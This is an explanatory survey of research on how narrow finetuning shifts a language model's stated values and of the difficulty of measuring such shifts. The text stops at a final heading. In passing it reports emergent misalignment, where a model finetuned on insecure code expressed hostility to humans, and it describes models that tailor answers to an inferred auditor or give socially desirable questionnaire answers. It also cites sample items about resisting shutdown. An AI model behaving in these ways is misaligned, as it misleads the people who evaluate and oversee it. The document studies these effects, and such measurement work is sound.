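# Side effects of narrow finetuning on a language model's stated values and opinions

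## What it means to say that a finetune changed a model's values

Narrow finetuning is the further training of a language model on a small dataset limited to one task or topic. Companies use it to give a general chat model a house style or specialist knowledge. The finetuned model sometimes also answers differently on topics that weren't in the training data, such as criminal justice or gay marriage. Research on these side effects grew after emergent misalignment, the 2025 finding that training a model to write insecure code could make it express hostility to humans. Many papers describe the effect as a change in the model's values or beliefs, although questionnaire scores can also change for reasons unrelated to values.

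### The training methods

Developers first pretrain a chat model to predict text. They run an enormous collection of documents through a network and adjust its weights, the numbers that fix its behaviour, so that it gives more probability to whichever token (a word or piece of a word) comes next. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, compare the result to an author who must model the psychology of many characters. In post-training, developers train the network further on dialogues between a user and an assistant to make the assistant's replies helpful and accurate. Post-training takes much less computation than pretraining. Türkoğlu (2026), in *Large Language Models*, reports that pretraining GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days (a unit of total arithmetic), while post-training its successor, InstructGPT, took 4.9 for the supervised stage and 60 for the reinforcement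 learning stage. Human raters still preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

Supervised finetuning trains a model on prompts paired with the answers the trainer wants. It raises the probability of each answer token by token, usually over several passes through the dataset. The objective doesn't distinguish the parts of an answer that matter from the rest, so a model trained on an accountant's replies moves towards their length, tone and readiness to commit as much as towards their conclusions. *WildTrace* (2026) lists format, style and instruction following as the purposes of supervised finetuning.

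Preference optimisation works from comparisons. Each prompt comes with two answers, one preferred and one rejected. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is the best-known method that, as Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains, learns straight from these pairs without first building a separate model of what people like. Training maximises the average, over all pairs, of

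$$\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

Here x is the prompt, y_w the preferred answer, y_l the rejected one, π the model in training and π_ref a fixed reference, normally the model before this training. Each fraction measures how much likelier an answer has become relative to that reference. The function σ maps the difference to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how heavily departures from the reference count. The total rises when the preferred answer's fraction grows relative to the rejected one's, so the model learns whatever distinguishes the two answers. If the preferred answers are both kinder and more left-wing, the pairs alone do not determine which of these traits it learns.

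In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers, a scorer grades them, and training makes the better ones more likely. The scorer may be a network that predicts human preferences or a simple rule, such as checking whether a sum is correct. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) compares each answer's reward with the average for several answers to the same prompt. If four answers earn 1, 1, 0 and 0, the average is 0.5, so training makes the two that earned 1 more likely. An older algorithm, PPO, estimates this baseline with a second network (*Can Post-Training Transform LLMs into Causal Reasoners?*, 2026). *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides the field mainly by whether a model learns from answers supplied from outside or from its own. Supervised finetuning can teach a model to produce text it would almost never have produced unprompted,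 whereas reinforcement learning depends on answers the model already produces. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* guide warns that reinforcement learning cannot help a model that never succeeds at the task.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) determines which numbers training can change, and it works with any of these objectives. *Overlap, Unique and Conflict* (2026) uses it for supervised finetuning, DPO and GRPO. LoRA freezes the original weights, adds the product of two thin matrices to a weight matrix, and trains only the thin matrices. A matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 holds about 16.8 million numbers, while a rank-16 adapter for it holds 131,072, less than 1 percent as many. Training so few numbers does not necessarily keep the effects small. In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, Terry (2026) used rank-32 adapters to teach a model its favourite teams,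 and the model's answers on abortion and gun rights also changed.

OpenAI defines finetuning as continued training on a smaller, domain-specific dataset. A finetune is narrow when it uses few examples, all from one task or topic. Terry's two datasets had 98 and 99 examples, all replies to the same question about sports teams. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat, 2026) used 50 to 200 question-and-answer pairs at a time, on subjects such as economics and musical taste. These are ordinary sizes for finetuning datasets. OpenAI accepts as few as 10 examples and reports gains from 50 to 100, according to its *Supervised fine-tuning* guide. Training can also specialise a model without being narrow. The information company Thomson Reuters continued the pretraining of an open model on 200 billion tokens of legal, regulatory, news and other text, according to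 *What I learned from companies training their own models* (Lorica, 2026).

### Stated value, shift and side effect

A stated value is an evaluative position that a model expresses when asked, such as that abortion should be legal or that a firm owes more to its staff than to its shareholders. The definition is deliberately limited to the model's answer and leaves open what the model does elsewhere.

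To compare stated values, researchers turn answers into numbers. They ask for a rating, or they use a judge, a language model that scores another model's answers. The shift is then the finetuned model's score minus the starting model's score on the same questions. The starting model is the model as it was just before the finetune, usually an already trained chat model. (Terry and Graham and colleagues call it the base model, a term that Marks and colleagues reserve for a network fresh from pretraining.) For a prompt p and a dimension k, such as social values, Graham and colleagues define the shift as

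$$\text{shift}_k(p) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} F_i - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} S_i$$

where N is the number of times each model answers the prompt, F_i is the score on dimension k of the finetuned model's i-th answer, and S_i is the score of the starting model's. Chat models usually pick their words partly at random, so one answer per model would say little. The average hides something as well. A shift of 0.2 can mean that every answer moved slightly, or that one answer in five moved by a full point and the others stayed where they were.

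A side effect is a shift on questions that the training data did not cover and the trainer did not intend to affect. If a trainer finetunes a model on arguments against compulsory office days and it then opposes them, the training worked. If its answers on prison sentences also change, that is a side effect, unless the trainer chose the office arguments as an indirect way to change those answers. A finetune on one topic may also have covered part of another. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) notes that survey questions on religion, for example, sometimes bear explicitly on politics or gender.

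Saying that a finetune changed a model's values does not require that the model believe anything. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, treat a belief as a hidden quantity that lets an observer predict a model's responses across many prompts. They asked models 16 differently framed questions about each case, such as whether to test a given patient for kidney disease. For the most capable models, a single number inferred from some of the responses predicted the others well. One answer alone is weak evidence of such a quantity. Philosophers who take beliefs to be dispositions have a similar standard. According to *AI Wellbeing* (2025), they judge what a system believes by its total set of dispositions. Smolin and Wilder studied uncertain facts, so their results do not show that a model's values would predict its answers equally well.

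A persona is a character that the model can simulate, with its own traits, aims and opinions. Marks and colleagues argue that post-training refines one such character, the Assistant, and that it makes sense to attribute beliefs and values to the Assistant, even if attributing them to the network is problematic. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly describes post-training as selecting one persona from the many the model learned in pretraining. On this view, "the model's values" means the Assistant's values, and a finetune changes them by changing who the Assistant is. Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete the account is.

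A disposition to act is what the model tends to do when given a task, such as which applicant it shortlists or which payment it flags. This disposition can differ from the model's stated values, and Smolin and Wilder cite earlier work that found models' stated beliefs and actions inconsistent.

### Why a firm would want to know

Suppose a firm finetunes a chat model on fifty polite, professional answers in the style of its HR consultants, so that managers get consistent advice. In one example, a manager asks about bringing everyone back to the office five days a week, and the answer advises caution because such mandates fall hardest on carers and disabled employees. The firm doesn't check what the finetuned model says about policing, because it didn't train the model on that topic.

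Graham and colleagues built a dataset very similar to this one, with 50 HR answers, and finetuned GPT-4.1, an OpenAI chat model, on it. The model moved left across ten political dimensions outside the training topic, about 90 percent as far as a model they had trained on deliberately left-leaning economics. Finetuning on answers to 62 business and finance questions, such as those on portfolio allocation and pricing, moved the model left or right depending on the answers' slant.

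Firms already know this problem as a loss of skill. Thomson Reuters began with simple LoRA finetunes, which improved the models on the target tasks but worsened other capabilities, Lorica reports. A firm that tests for skill will notice such losses, but it may not notice a drift in opinion until an employee asks the HR assistant about a strike or another department borrows the model. OpenAI closed its self-serve finetuning to new users on 7 May 2026 and will accept no new jobs from anyone from 6 January 2027, according to its *Deprecations* page. Firms can still download the weights of open models and train them themselves. AT&T has customised one on telecoms data, according to Mint's *Why AT&T Is Betting Big on Open-Weight AI*.

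What the firm should do depends on why the model's score changed. If the slant of the HR answers caused the change, the firm can rewrite them. If any fifty answers would have had the same effect, rewriting them won't help. If the score only varied by chance, the firm doesn't need to fix anything.

### The argument in five premises

The claim that a finetune changed a model's values rests on five premises:

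1. The score moved by more than noise.
2. This training content moved it, and not finetuning as such.
3. The position moved, and not only the amount of hedging, agreement or caution.
4. The model holds the new view across repeated samples and wordings.
5. The change shows beyond survey answers.

The first two premises support only the claim that this content changed the scores. Adding the third supports the claim that the content changed the positions the model states. The claim that it changed the model's values, in the everyday sense of something that lasts and guides conduct, requires the last two as well.

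Sampling noise alone can invalidate the argument. Suppose the firm asks a yes-or-no question twenty times before the finetune and twenty times after, and the number of yeses rises from ten to thirteen. An unchanged model that was evenly split would show a gap of three or more about four times in ten. The finetune may have caused a real and lasting change of view, but the firm has no grounds for saying so.

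Terry's sports finetunes are a good reason for caution about the second premise. Terry expected the model that favoured coastal teams to turn liberal and the one that favoured Southern teams to turn conservative. Both differed from the starting model on many of nine political questions, but usually in similar ways. Opposite regional loyalties are a poor explanation for a common shift. A better one is something the two datasets share, perhaps the bare format of a question of taste and a blunt reply. Such a shift could be large and stable even if it had nothing to do with which teams the model learned to name.

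A model's average score on a statement can rise after a finetune even if its position stays the same. For example, 100 answers might include 30 that agree, 10 that disagree and 60 that take no side. If agreement counts as 1, disagreement as −1 and taking no side as 0, the average is 0.2. If 75 answers agree and 25 disagree after the finetune, the average rises to 0.5, but the share of agreement among answers that take a side is still three in four. Terry raises the related possibility that the sports models mainly learned to voice opinions at all, since their training data consisted entirely of unambiguous opinions.

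A finetuned model may also give the new answer and then contradict it. The Southern-team model occasionally rated its support for gay marriage at 1 on a scale from 0 to 9, whereas the starting model almost always gave 9. Terry kept that low rating fixed and asked the model many times to explain it. One reply defended the 1, another said the rating should have been 9, and a third called marriage equality a basic human right. The average of such a model's ratings can shift clearly even though its answers don't express a single view.

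The last premise fails when finetuning changes only the model's questionnaire answers. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* describes finetuning on multiple-choice survey questions in which the model learned only the letter of an option. In one experiment, its free-form answers afterwards did not discernibly differ from the starting model's. Such a model might choose option B whatever the question and still write the same paragraphs as before. In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026), however, beliefs acquired in training changed behaviour on some tasks unrelated to the belief questionnaire.

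## Stated values: the questions asked and how the answers are scored

The size of a shift depends on which questions researchers ask and how they score the answers. The same finetuned model can show a large shift on one questionnaire and none on another. Political and ethical questions mostly come from surveys written for people, but researchers usually have to write their own questions about an AI's situation.

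### The questions in four domains

A political question asks for a position on how a society should govern itself, for example on taxes, crime or abortion. The Political Compass Test, a popular online questionnaire, has 62 propositions such as "The rich are too highly taxed" and "All authority should be questioned". The respondent picks one of four options, from strong disagreement to strong agreement, with no neutral option (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024, *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*). Weighted sums of the answers give two scores between −10 and 10, one for economic views (left to right) and one for social views (libertarian to authoritarian).

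The makers of the test do not publish the weights. Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (*Navigating the digital spectrum*, 2026) recovered them by submitting 372 random sets of answers to the website and fitting a linear formula to the results. Only 18 propositions affect the economic score, 43 affect the social score, and one affects neither. Switching from one extreme answer to the other on an economic proposition moves the economic score by 1.11 points on average. A finetuned model's economic score could therefore shift by more than two points if the model made this switch on two propositions and changed no other answers.

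OpinionsQA takes its questions from the American Trends Panel, a Pew Research Center survey of US adults. The World Values Survey covers social, political, economic, religious and cultural values in many countries, with questions such as how important family is in the respondent's life. *The Generation Gap* (2024) put 249 of the survey's questions to language models, leaving out ten that require demographic information. Because thousands of people have answered these surveys, researchers can score a model by whose answers its own resemble. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026) distinguishes this approach from scoring with a fixed key, as on the Political Compass.

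Ethical questions cover what makes an action right or wrong, or which of two actions to take. In the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, respondents rate how relevant considerations are to their moral judgements, from "not at all relevant" to "extremely relevant". *Tailored to you* (2026) reprints some of these, including whether someone suffered emotionally and whether someone betrayed their group. The list also has a catch item, whether someone was good at maths. A finetuned model that rates this as highly relevant has probably started giving high ratings to everything. The Portrait Values Questionnaire, which has 40-item and 21-item versions, covers the ten basic values in the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, such as benevolence and power. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) adds scales for utilitarian judgement and for the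 preference for social hierarchy. Researchers also use dilemmas. MoralChoice, one of the test sets in *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), has 587 scenarios with a fairly clear answer and 680 without one.

AI-specific questions concern the model's relation to the people who build and run it: whether it should accept shutdown, whether humans should be able to inspect and correct it, and whether it may acquire money, computing power or access that its task doesn't need. Typical items would be "Should an AI system try to prevent its own shutdown?" and "May an AI agent keep a password it no longer needs?" Surveys for people have no such items, so there are no human answers to compare with, and researchers write the items themselves or have a language model write them. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) presents a questionnaire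 made for language models, but its scales, such as deference and guardedness, describe a model's general manner more than its views on oversight. Because there is no standard set of questions, two papers that both report a changed attitude to oversight may have measured different things.

Existential questions are about death, meaning, religion, and the model's own nature and continuation. Of these topics, only religion has established items, with five in the Political Compass and a whole group in the World Values Survey. Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, wrote their own item: "Should religion play a role in the organization of social life and politics?" Seven of the nine models they tested said no. For the other topics, researchers again depend on their own items, such as "Would anything of value be lost if a newer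 model replaced you?" This question is close to the AI-specific one about shutdown, so a researcher who puts both in one set, under different domains, may count a single change as two side effects.

### Turning answers into numbers

The cheapest method doesn't require the model to write anything. The prompt ends with a proposition and four lettered options, and the researcher reads how likely the model is to continue with each letter. Debevc and colleagues run the prompt through the network once, take the raw scores (logits) of the four letters, ignore all other tokens, and rescale so that the four probabilities sum to 1:

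$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{4} e^{z_j}}$$

Here z_i is the logit of letter i. The expected score is the sum of each option's probability times its points. Suppose A to D are worth −2, −1, 1 and 2 points, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.02, 0.04, 0.10 and 0.04. Rescaling these to sum to 1 gives 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.2, so the expected score is 0.5. This score has no sampling error, but it leaves out the other 80 percent of the probability, which may have belonged to the opening words of a refusal or a balanced essay. If finetuning moved that 80 percent onto the letters without changing their proportions, the model would go from answering with a letter 20 percent of the time to always doing so, and the score would still be 0.5.

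Models also favour some letters and positions regardless of what the options mean. On the Political Compass, a model that always chooses the first option gets a social score of +4.36, which looks clearly authoritarian. Debevc and colleagues avoid this by averaging over four arrangements in which they reverse the options, the letters, both or neither. A model that ignores the propositions then scores zero, which looks like centrism. Their smallest model, Gemma 3 1B, scored near the centre, but its individual answers pointed in the left-libertarian direction half the time, as expected by chance, so its score was no evidence of moderate views.

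In forced choice, the prompt instructs the model to name exactly one option. The researcher extracts the option from the answer, converts it to points and averages over several samples. Röttger and colleagues reviewed twelve papers that gave language models the Political Compass and found that ten used forced choice. When they removed the instruction to choose, four of their ten models gave no valid answer to any proposition. The most compliant model, a version of Mistral 7B, gave valid answers to 75.8 percent of them. In a sample of 100 invalid answers, the models stressed in 95 that they could not express an opinion, argued for both sides in 63, argued for one side in 22 and refused to answer in 6.

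Forced-choice questions hide the difference between a balanced discussion and a firm view, because both are recorded as the same kind of answer. The score can also depend on how strongly the researcher pressures the model to choose. Llama 2 models usually complied with a plain instruction to pick an option, but when the prompt added that the user would otherwise lose their job, the models stopped giving valid answers.

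Free answers, such as a blog post or a piece of advice, are closer to what users request. A judge model receives each text with a scoring guide and returns a label or a number, and people check a sample of its decisions. Current judges can evidently tell which side a text takes. Röttger and colleagues had GPT-4 label each text as agreeing with the proposition, disagreeing or neither. On 200 texts that two of them had also labelled, GPT-4 was right 99 percent of the time for one model's texts and 100 percent for the other's. Alali and colleagues checked 60 of their own judge's labels by hand and found 58 correct.

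Measuring how far a text leans is harder. *PoliticsBench* (Khetan and Khetan, 2026) used three judge models to score answers in political role-play from −100 (right) to 100 (left). To calibrate the scale, the judges also scored three control texts. The left-wing text averaged 50.1, the right-wing text −62.3 and the balanced text 15.5, so a score of 15 is roughly neutral. Subtracting the score before a finetune from the score after it removes a constant offset like this, but not an error that depends on style. If a finetune makes answers blunter and the judge rates blunter answers as more extreme, the score will change even if the political position stays the same.

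Debevc and colleagues also combined the two formats by having the model write freely and then pick the option that fit its own text. When both the text and the choice were unambiguous, they matched in 95.0 percent of cases, but in only 75.3 percent for Gemma 3 1B, so a small model can misclassify its own answer.

Pairwise comparison replaces ratings with contests. The researcher sets two values against each other in a dilemma, records which one the model's answer favours, and repeats this for many pairs. The Bradley-Terry model, which also underlies Elo ratings in chess, then gives each value i a strength θ_i, so that

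$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{e^{\theta_i}}{e^{\theta_i} + e^{\theta_j}} = \sigma(\theta_i - \theta_j)$$

where σ is the same function as in the DPO objective. To fit the model, a computer searches for the strengths that make the observed results most probable. Only differences between strengths matter, so the researcher can set one of them to zero.

Suppose a model favours honesty over kindness in 75 of 100 dilemmas, and kindness over loyalty in 67 of 100. If we set the strength of kindness to 0, honesty gets 1.1, the natural logarithm of 75/25, and loyalty gets −0.7. The gap of 1.8 between honesty and loyalty corresponds to the model favouring honesty in about 86 of 100 dilemmas, even though no dilemma tested that pair.

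Tim, a researcher who published interim results on the forum LessWrong, used Bradley-Terry models to estimate the strength of 3,302 values from answers to 43,960 questions that set them against each other. An extra term corrected for questions whose wording favoured one side. Tim then tested whether strengths estimated from 90 percent of the data predicted the winners in the rest. The predictions were right 88.1 percent of the time for Grok-4 and 62.4 percent for o4-mini, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Because a ranking of values describes o4-mini's answers poorly, a change in its ranking after finetuning would be hard to interpret.

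Even a good fit gives only relative strengths. If finetuning weakened every value equally, the contests would come out as before and the strengths would not change. The strengths also put the values in a single order, which hides circular preferences. Suppose a language model chooses honesty over kindness, kindness over loyalty, and loyalty over honesty, each in three dilemmas out of four. All three values then get the same strength, just as they would if the language model chose at random.

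### Sensitivity to wording and format

The strongest criticism of questionnaires came from Röttger and colleagues, who put each Political Compass proposition to Mistral 7B and GPT-3.5 in ten nearly identical wordings, asking for the model's "view" instead of its "opinion", for example. Mistral gave contradictory answers on 14 of the 62 propositions and GPT-3.5 on 23. GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when the prompt asked for its "thoughts", but disagreed when it asked for its "view". Mistral's economic score moved from −3.6 to −6.0 depending on the wording. For each model, the two most distant results were further apart than Joe Biden and Donald Trump were on the test's own 2020 chart.

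The answers also depended on format. On 23 propositions for Mistral and 19 for GPT-3.5, most multiple-choice answers agreed with the proposition but most free texts disagreed, and the reverse never happened. If the models had only been unstable, some answers should have changed in the other direction, so the multiple-choice format itself probably encouraged agreement. The free texts also varied across ten writing tasks, with Mistral taking both sides on 10 propositions and GPT-3.5 on 13.

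In *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in Large Language Model Survey Responses*, Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier (2025) ran more than 167,000 simulated interviews with World Values Survey questions. All nine of their models favoured the last option in the list. When they moved an option from first to last place, Llama 3.1 8B chose it more than twenty times as often. The best models, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro, often gave exactly the same distribution of answers to more than half of the questions after a change in the prompt, whereas Llama 3.2 1B did so for fewer than 5 percent on average. Eight of the nine models were least stable when a question was paraphrased and its options were reversed at the same time. Most models were also less stable on a ten-point scale than on a four-point one, and including a middle option shifted the larger models' answers towards the centre.

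*Political Persuasion and Endorsement in Large Language Models* (2026) asked models how far they would support political content online, then repeated the question with different wording and the five-point scale reversed. After the researchers converted the reversed ratings back to the original scale, the two ratings of the same tweet still differed by 1.05 points on average, about a quarter of the scale's range. For news items, the difference was 0.81. A researcher who worded the question differently before and after finetuning could mistake such a difference for an effect of the finetuning.

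Some wordings also shift models' answers politically. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) compared questions that used one side's preferred terms with questions that used the other's, and added political assumptions to other questions. In the main analysis, all seven models moved towards the assumed position, in both free text and multiple choice. Assumptions had a larger effect than loaded terms (1.22 against 0.88 points among the open-weight models).

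Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024) found more stability in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* They tested large models on about 8,000 questions covering more than 300 topics in English, Chinese, German and Japanese. They compared each model's answers across paraphrases, related questions on one topic, multiple-choice and free-text formats, and translations. They measured inconsistency with a score based on the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero when the distributions of answers are identical. They also surveyed 165 people for comparison, which most papers of this kind don't do. Across related questions on a topic, people had an average inconsistency of 0.29, compared with 0.19 for the chat version of Llama 3 and 0.12 for the version without chat training. Across paraphrases, the large models were about as consistent as people.

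The averages hide large differences between topics. Chat-trained Llama 3 scored about 0 on women's rights and about 0.4 on euthanasia. Moore and colleagues found that models were generally more consistent on uncontroversial topics, such as national parks, than on controversial ones. Before-and-after comparisons usually focus on controversial topics, where the reassuring average applies least.

Moore and colleagues disagree with Röttger and colleagues less than the two papers' conclusions suggest. Röttger and colleagues counted outright contradictions in two models, one of them small, on a test made up largely of contested claims. Moore and colleagues measured distances between answer distributions in models with at least 34 billion parameters and included easy topics. *The Generation Gap* shows how much the result depends on the measure. Eight prompts produced inconsistent answers to 56.3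 percent of World Values Survey questions, but on 95.5 percent of questions, more than half of the answers fell on the same option or one next to it, so most of the inconsistency consisted of small movements along the scale.

Recent political tests mostly support this picture. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) had models vote on real parliamentary motions. Smaller models sometimes changed their vote when the researchers paraphrased the prompt, but GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini rarely did, and the overall ideological pattern held under every wording. GPT-3.5 was one of the two unstable models in Röttger and colleagues' experiments, so part of the difference must come from the task. Voting for or against a concrete motion is a natural response, whereas a slogan such as "the freer the market, the freer the people" leaves much to interpretation.

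Alali and colleagues tested models more aggressively, asking nine of them about 24 issues, such as the status of Crimea, and trying to change their answers with counterarguments, arguments for both sides, reversed questions and other languages. The stance stayed the same throughout in 118 of the 216 combinations of model and issue, and in about four in five when the questions were only paraphrased. In *PoliticsBench*, the role-play put models under increasing pressure to take a position, but no model's overall political score moved by more than 8.5 points on the 200-point scale between the first stage and the last. Debevc and colleagues sampled 300 prompt configurations per condition and still found that the larger models leaned left and libertarian. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends the Political Compass by citing earlier work in which different questionnaires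 showed bias in the same direction.

These tests show that a model leans consistently in one political direction, but how far it leans is less certain. In experiments by Debevc and colleagues, changing only the language often moved scores by 0.5 to 0.8 points. A finetune that moves a model from clearly left to clearly right would stand out from such effects, but a half-point shift could easily come from translation.

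Stable scores may also depend on what the model infers about the user. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, gave six models the Political Compass and two sets of Pew questions. All six leaned left on all three. On the 500 most partisan questions from the American Trends Panel, the models' answers were closer to Democrats' answers than to Republicans' on 70 to 77 percent of items. That share fell to between 14 and 43 percent when the researchers added a sentence in which the user identified as a conservative Republican. When the user identified as a progressive Democrat instead, the answers moved only slightly to the left. When asked which answer an unidentified user wanted, the models chose the Democrats' preferred option 75 percent of the time.

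Finetuning could change this adjustment to the user without changing any default position. In the HR dataset, for example, every question comes from a manager. After training on it, the model might answer an anonymous survey question as if a manager had asked it. Its questionnaire answers would shift politically, even though it would give a user who stated their politics the same answers as before.

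In *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Psychology*, Song, Choi and colleagues (2025) raise a different problem, which is that established questionnaire items reveal what they measure. For example, a personality item about having "a forgiving nature" is easy to recognize as a measure of agreeableness. Song and colleagues gave models an item and a definition of a trait or value, and asked whether the item measured it. They scored the replies with F1, a measure of classification accuracy that reaches 1 when there are no errors. The models averaged between 0.68 and 0.84 on four established questionnaires, but 0.10 on realistic user requests paired with possible replies. A simple text-similarity model, which has no views, matched 77 to 81 percent of the established items to the right definition.

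Song and colleagues then compared two value profiles for each of eight open models. One came from the questionnaires, and the other from the probability each model assigned to replies expressing particular values, given realistic requests for advice or opinions. The two versions of the Portrait Values Questionnaire ranked the ten values similarly, with an average rank correlation of 0.74, but the correlation between questionnaire and reply probabilities was only about 0.3. On the 40-item questionnaire, the value an item belonged to explained about 53 percent of the variation in scores, compared with 23 percent for random groupings. For the reply probabilities, it explained no more than chance. Song and colleagues conclude that the models recognise what an item is about and give the desirable answer.

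The low correlation alone does not prove this. The researchers fixed the replies in advance, so a model may have assigned one a low probability because of its phrasing, whatever value it expressed. They could compare two questionnaires with each other but had no second set of realistic requests, so the new measure's reliability is unclear, and an unreliable measure would correlate weakly with anything. The recognition test is more direct, and other evidence is consistent with it. *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses* reports that models gave more flattering personality profiles when a prompt contained ten questions instead of one, presumably because the survey's purpose became more obvious. The effect was stronger in larger and newer models.

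When questionnaire items are easy to recognise, a change in a model's score after finetuning is ambiguous. Training on polite and considerate answers could teach the model to choose whichever answer looks kind in a questionnaire, which would raise its benevolence score even if its advice to a user in a family dispute stayed the same.

### Choosing questions for a before-and-after comparison

Many of these problems matter less when measuring a shift than when interpreting a single score. If a model's opinion and its bias toward the last option are both the same before and after finetuning, subtracting one score from the other removes the bias. This fails if finetuning changes the bias itself, which is quite possible because finetuning often changes how a model treats instructions and answer formats. A useful question set therefore has to distinguish a change in opinion from a change in how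 the model reacts to the format.

It helps to ask both models each question in the same set of several wordings. If only one of five wordings produces a shift, the finetune has probably changed the model's reaction to a phrase rather than its opinion. The wordings should also vary the order of the options and the direction of the scale, because Rupprecht and colleagues found that combining paraphrase with reversal was especially disruptive. Reverse-worded statements also help to detect indiscriminate agreement, since a model with a consistent view should reject the reversed statement if it accepts the original.

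Asking for both forced and free answers lets researchers check one against the other. *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026) measures a model's stance towards each political post with five direct questions, such as whether the model agrees with the post or supports it, and two open tasks, writing a reply and writing a comment. The same design can be used to test a finetuned model. If only the forced answers change, finetuning may have affected only how the model answers questionnaires. A change in the free answers alone may mean that the judge is responding to a new style, so a person should read some of them. Researchers should use the same judge and instructions for the original and finetuned models, and count neutral answers and refusals separately instead of dropping them.

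The question set should also include some realistic requests whose purpose is less obvious than a standard questionnaire item's. For example, a user's question about a strike at their company can reveal the model's view on trade unions without resembling a survey. Such requests are harder to score and have no human averages to compare with, so they cannot replace the established questionnaires.

Averages can miss a change in how a model uses the rating scale, because ratings that spread towards both ends can leave the average almost unchanged. Researchers should therefore save every individual answer. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026), GPT-4o filled in a personality questionnaire while playing 100 different characters. Before finetuning, it chose one of the two extreme ratings 29.8 percent of the time. It did so 60.4 percent of the time after finetuning on insecure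 code, and 27.1 percent after finetuning on secure code.

Researchers should fix the items, the wordings and the scoring rule before they see any answers from the finetuned model. Among 200 questions, a few will show sizeable differences by chance, and a researcher who chooses the questions afterwards can easily invent an explanation for those few. The risk is greatest for AI-specific and existential questions, because researchers write most of these items themselves and can always write more. Before seeing the answers, researchers should also compare the items with the training data and set aside any that the data covers, since a shift on those items would not be a side effect.

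## Noise: how far scores move when nothing has changed

An unmodified chat model will usually get a slightly different score each time a researcher gives it the same questionnaire. A shift after finetuning is evidence of changed values only if it is larger than these differences. Because these differences have several causes, and measuring each one requires a different kind of repetition, a researcher who repeats the test in only one way will underestimate the noise.

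### Sources of variation

The most familiar source of noise is sampling, which researchers can measure by asking the same question many times. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, gave the same models 440 unsafe requests five times. The share of requests that a model fulfilled varied enough between runs that relying on a single run could affect a researcher's conclusions. Finetuned models generally varied more than starting models, so measuring sampling noise only on the starting model can underestimate it for the finetuned model.

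Setting the temperature to zero removes the randomness by making the model always pick the most likely word. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against this because it changes the behaviour under study. For example, if a finetune raises the probability of "yes" from 0.49 to 0.51, the model switches from always answering "no" at temperature zero to always answering "yes".

The judge also adds noise, and scores vary more between judges than when one judge scores the same answers twice. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 gave 94 percent of answers the same score the second time, but its agreement with GPT-4.1-mini was only moderate, at 0.63 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026), three judges assessed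 141 answers from a safety benchmark. Differences between the judges' average ratings accounted for 43.8 percent of the variance of the mean score, and disagreements about particular answers accounted for another 16.7 percent. Using the same judge for both models cancels the differences in average strictness but not the disagreements about particular answers.

A questionnaire also contains only some of the questions that could be asked about a topic. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls the resulting error data noise. Rerunning a test can't reveal it, because every rerun uses the same questions, so researchers have to estimate it from how much the shift varies between questions. Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the original emergent misalignment experiment on GPT-4o, comparing a model finetuned on insecure code with one finetuned on secure code. The gap in alignment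 scores was 32.1 percentage points on a question about the model's wish, but only 2.1 on a user's complaint about a husband. The gaps on all eight questions average 12.9 points, but they vary so much that a 95 percent interval for the average over all such questions runs from about 3 to 23. Sampling many more answers to the same eight questions would hardly narrow it. The original researchers had also picked these eight because they drew interesting answers. On their 48 preregistered questions, the misaligned share was 6 percent, compared with 20 percent on these eight.

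Researchers measure the effect of wording by asking each question in several paraphrases. Tests of knowledge seem fairly robust to wording. In Messing's data, accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, ranged only from 83.9 to 85.3 percent across four versions of the prompt. The contradictory answers that Röttger and colleagues got from models on the Political Compass suggest that we can't assume such a narrow range for opinions.

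Finally, finetuning itself is partly random. The training seed is a number that fixes a run's random choices, such as the order of the examples and the initial values of a LoRA adapter. With a new seed, the same data and settings give a slightly different model. Researchers can measure this variation only by repeating the finetune, and few do because it is expensive, as *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) notes.

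### Paired comparisons and error bars

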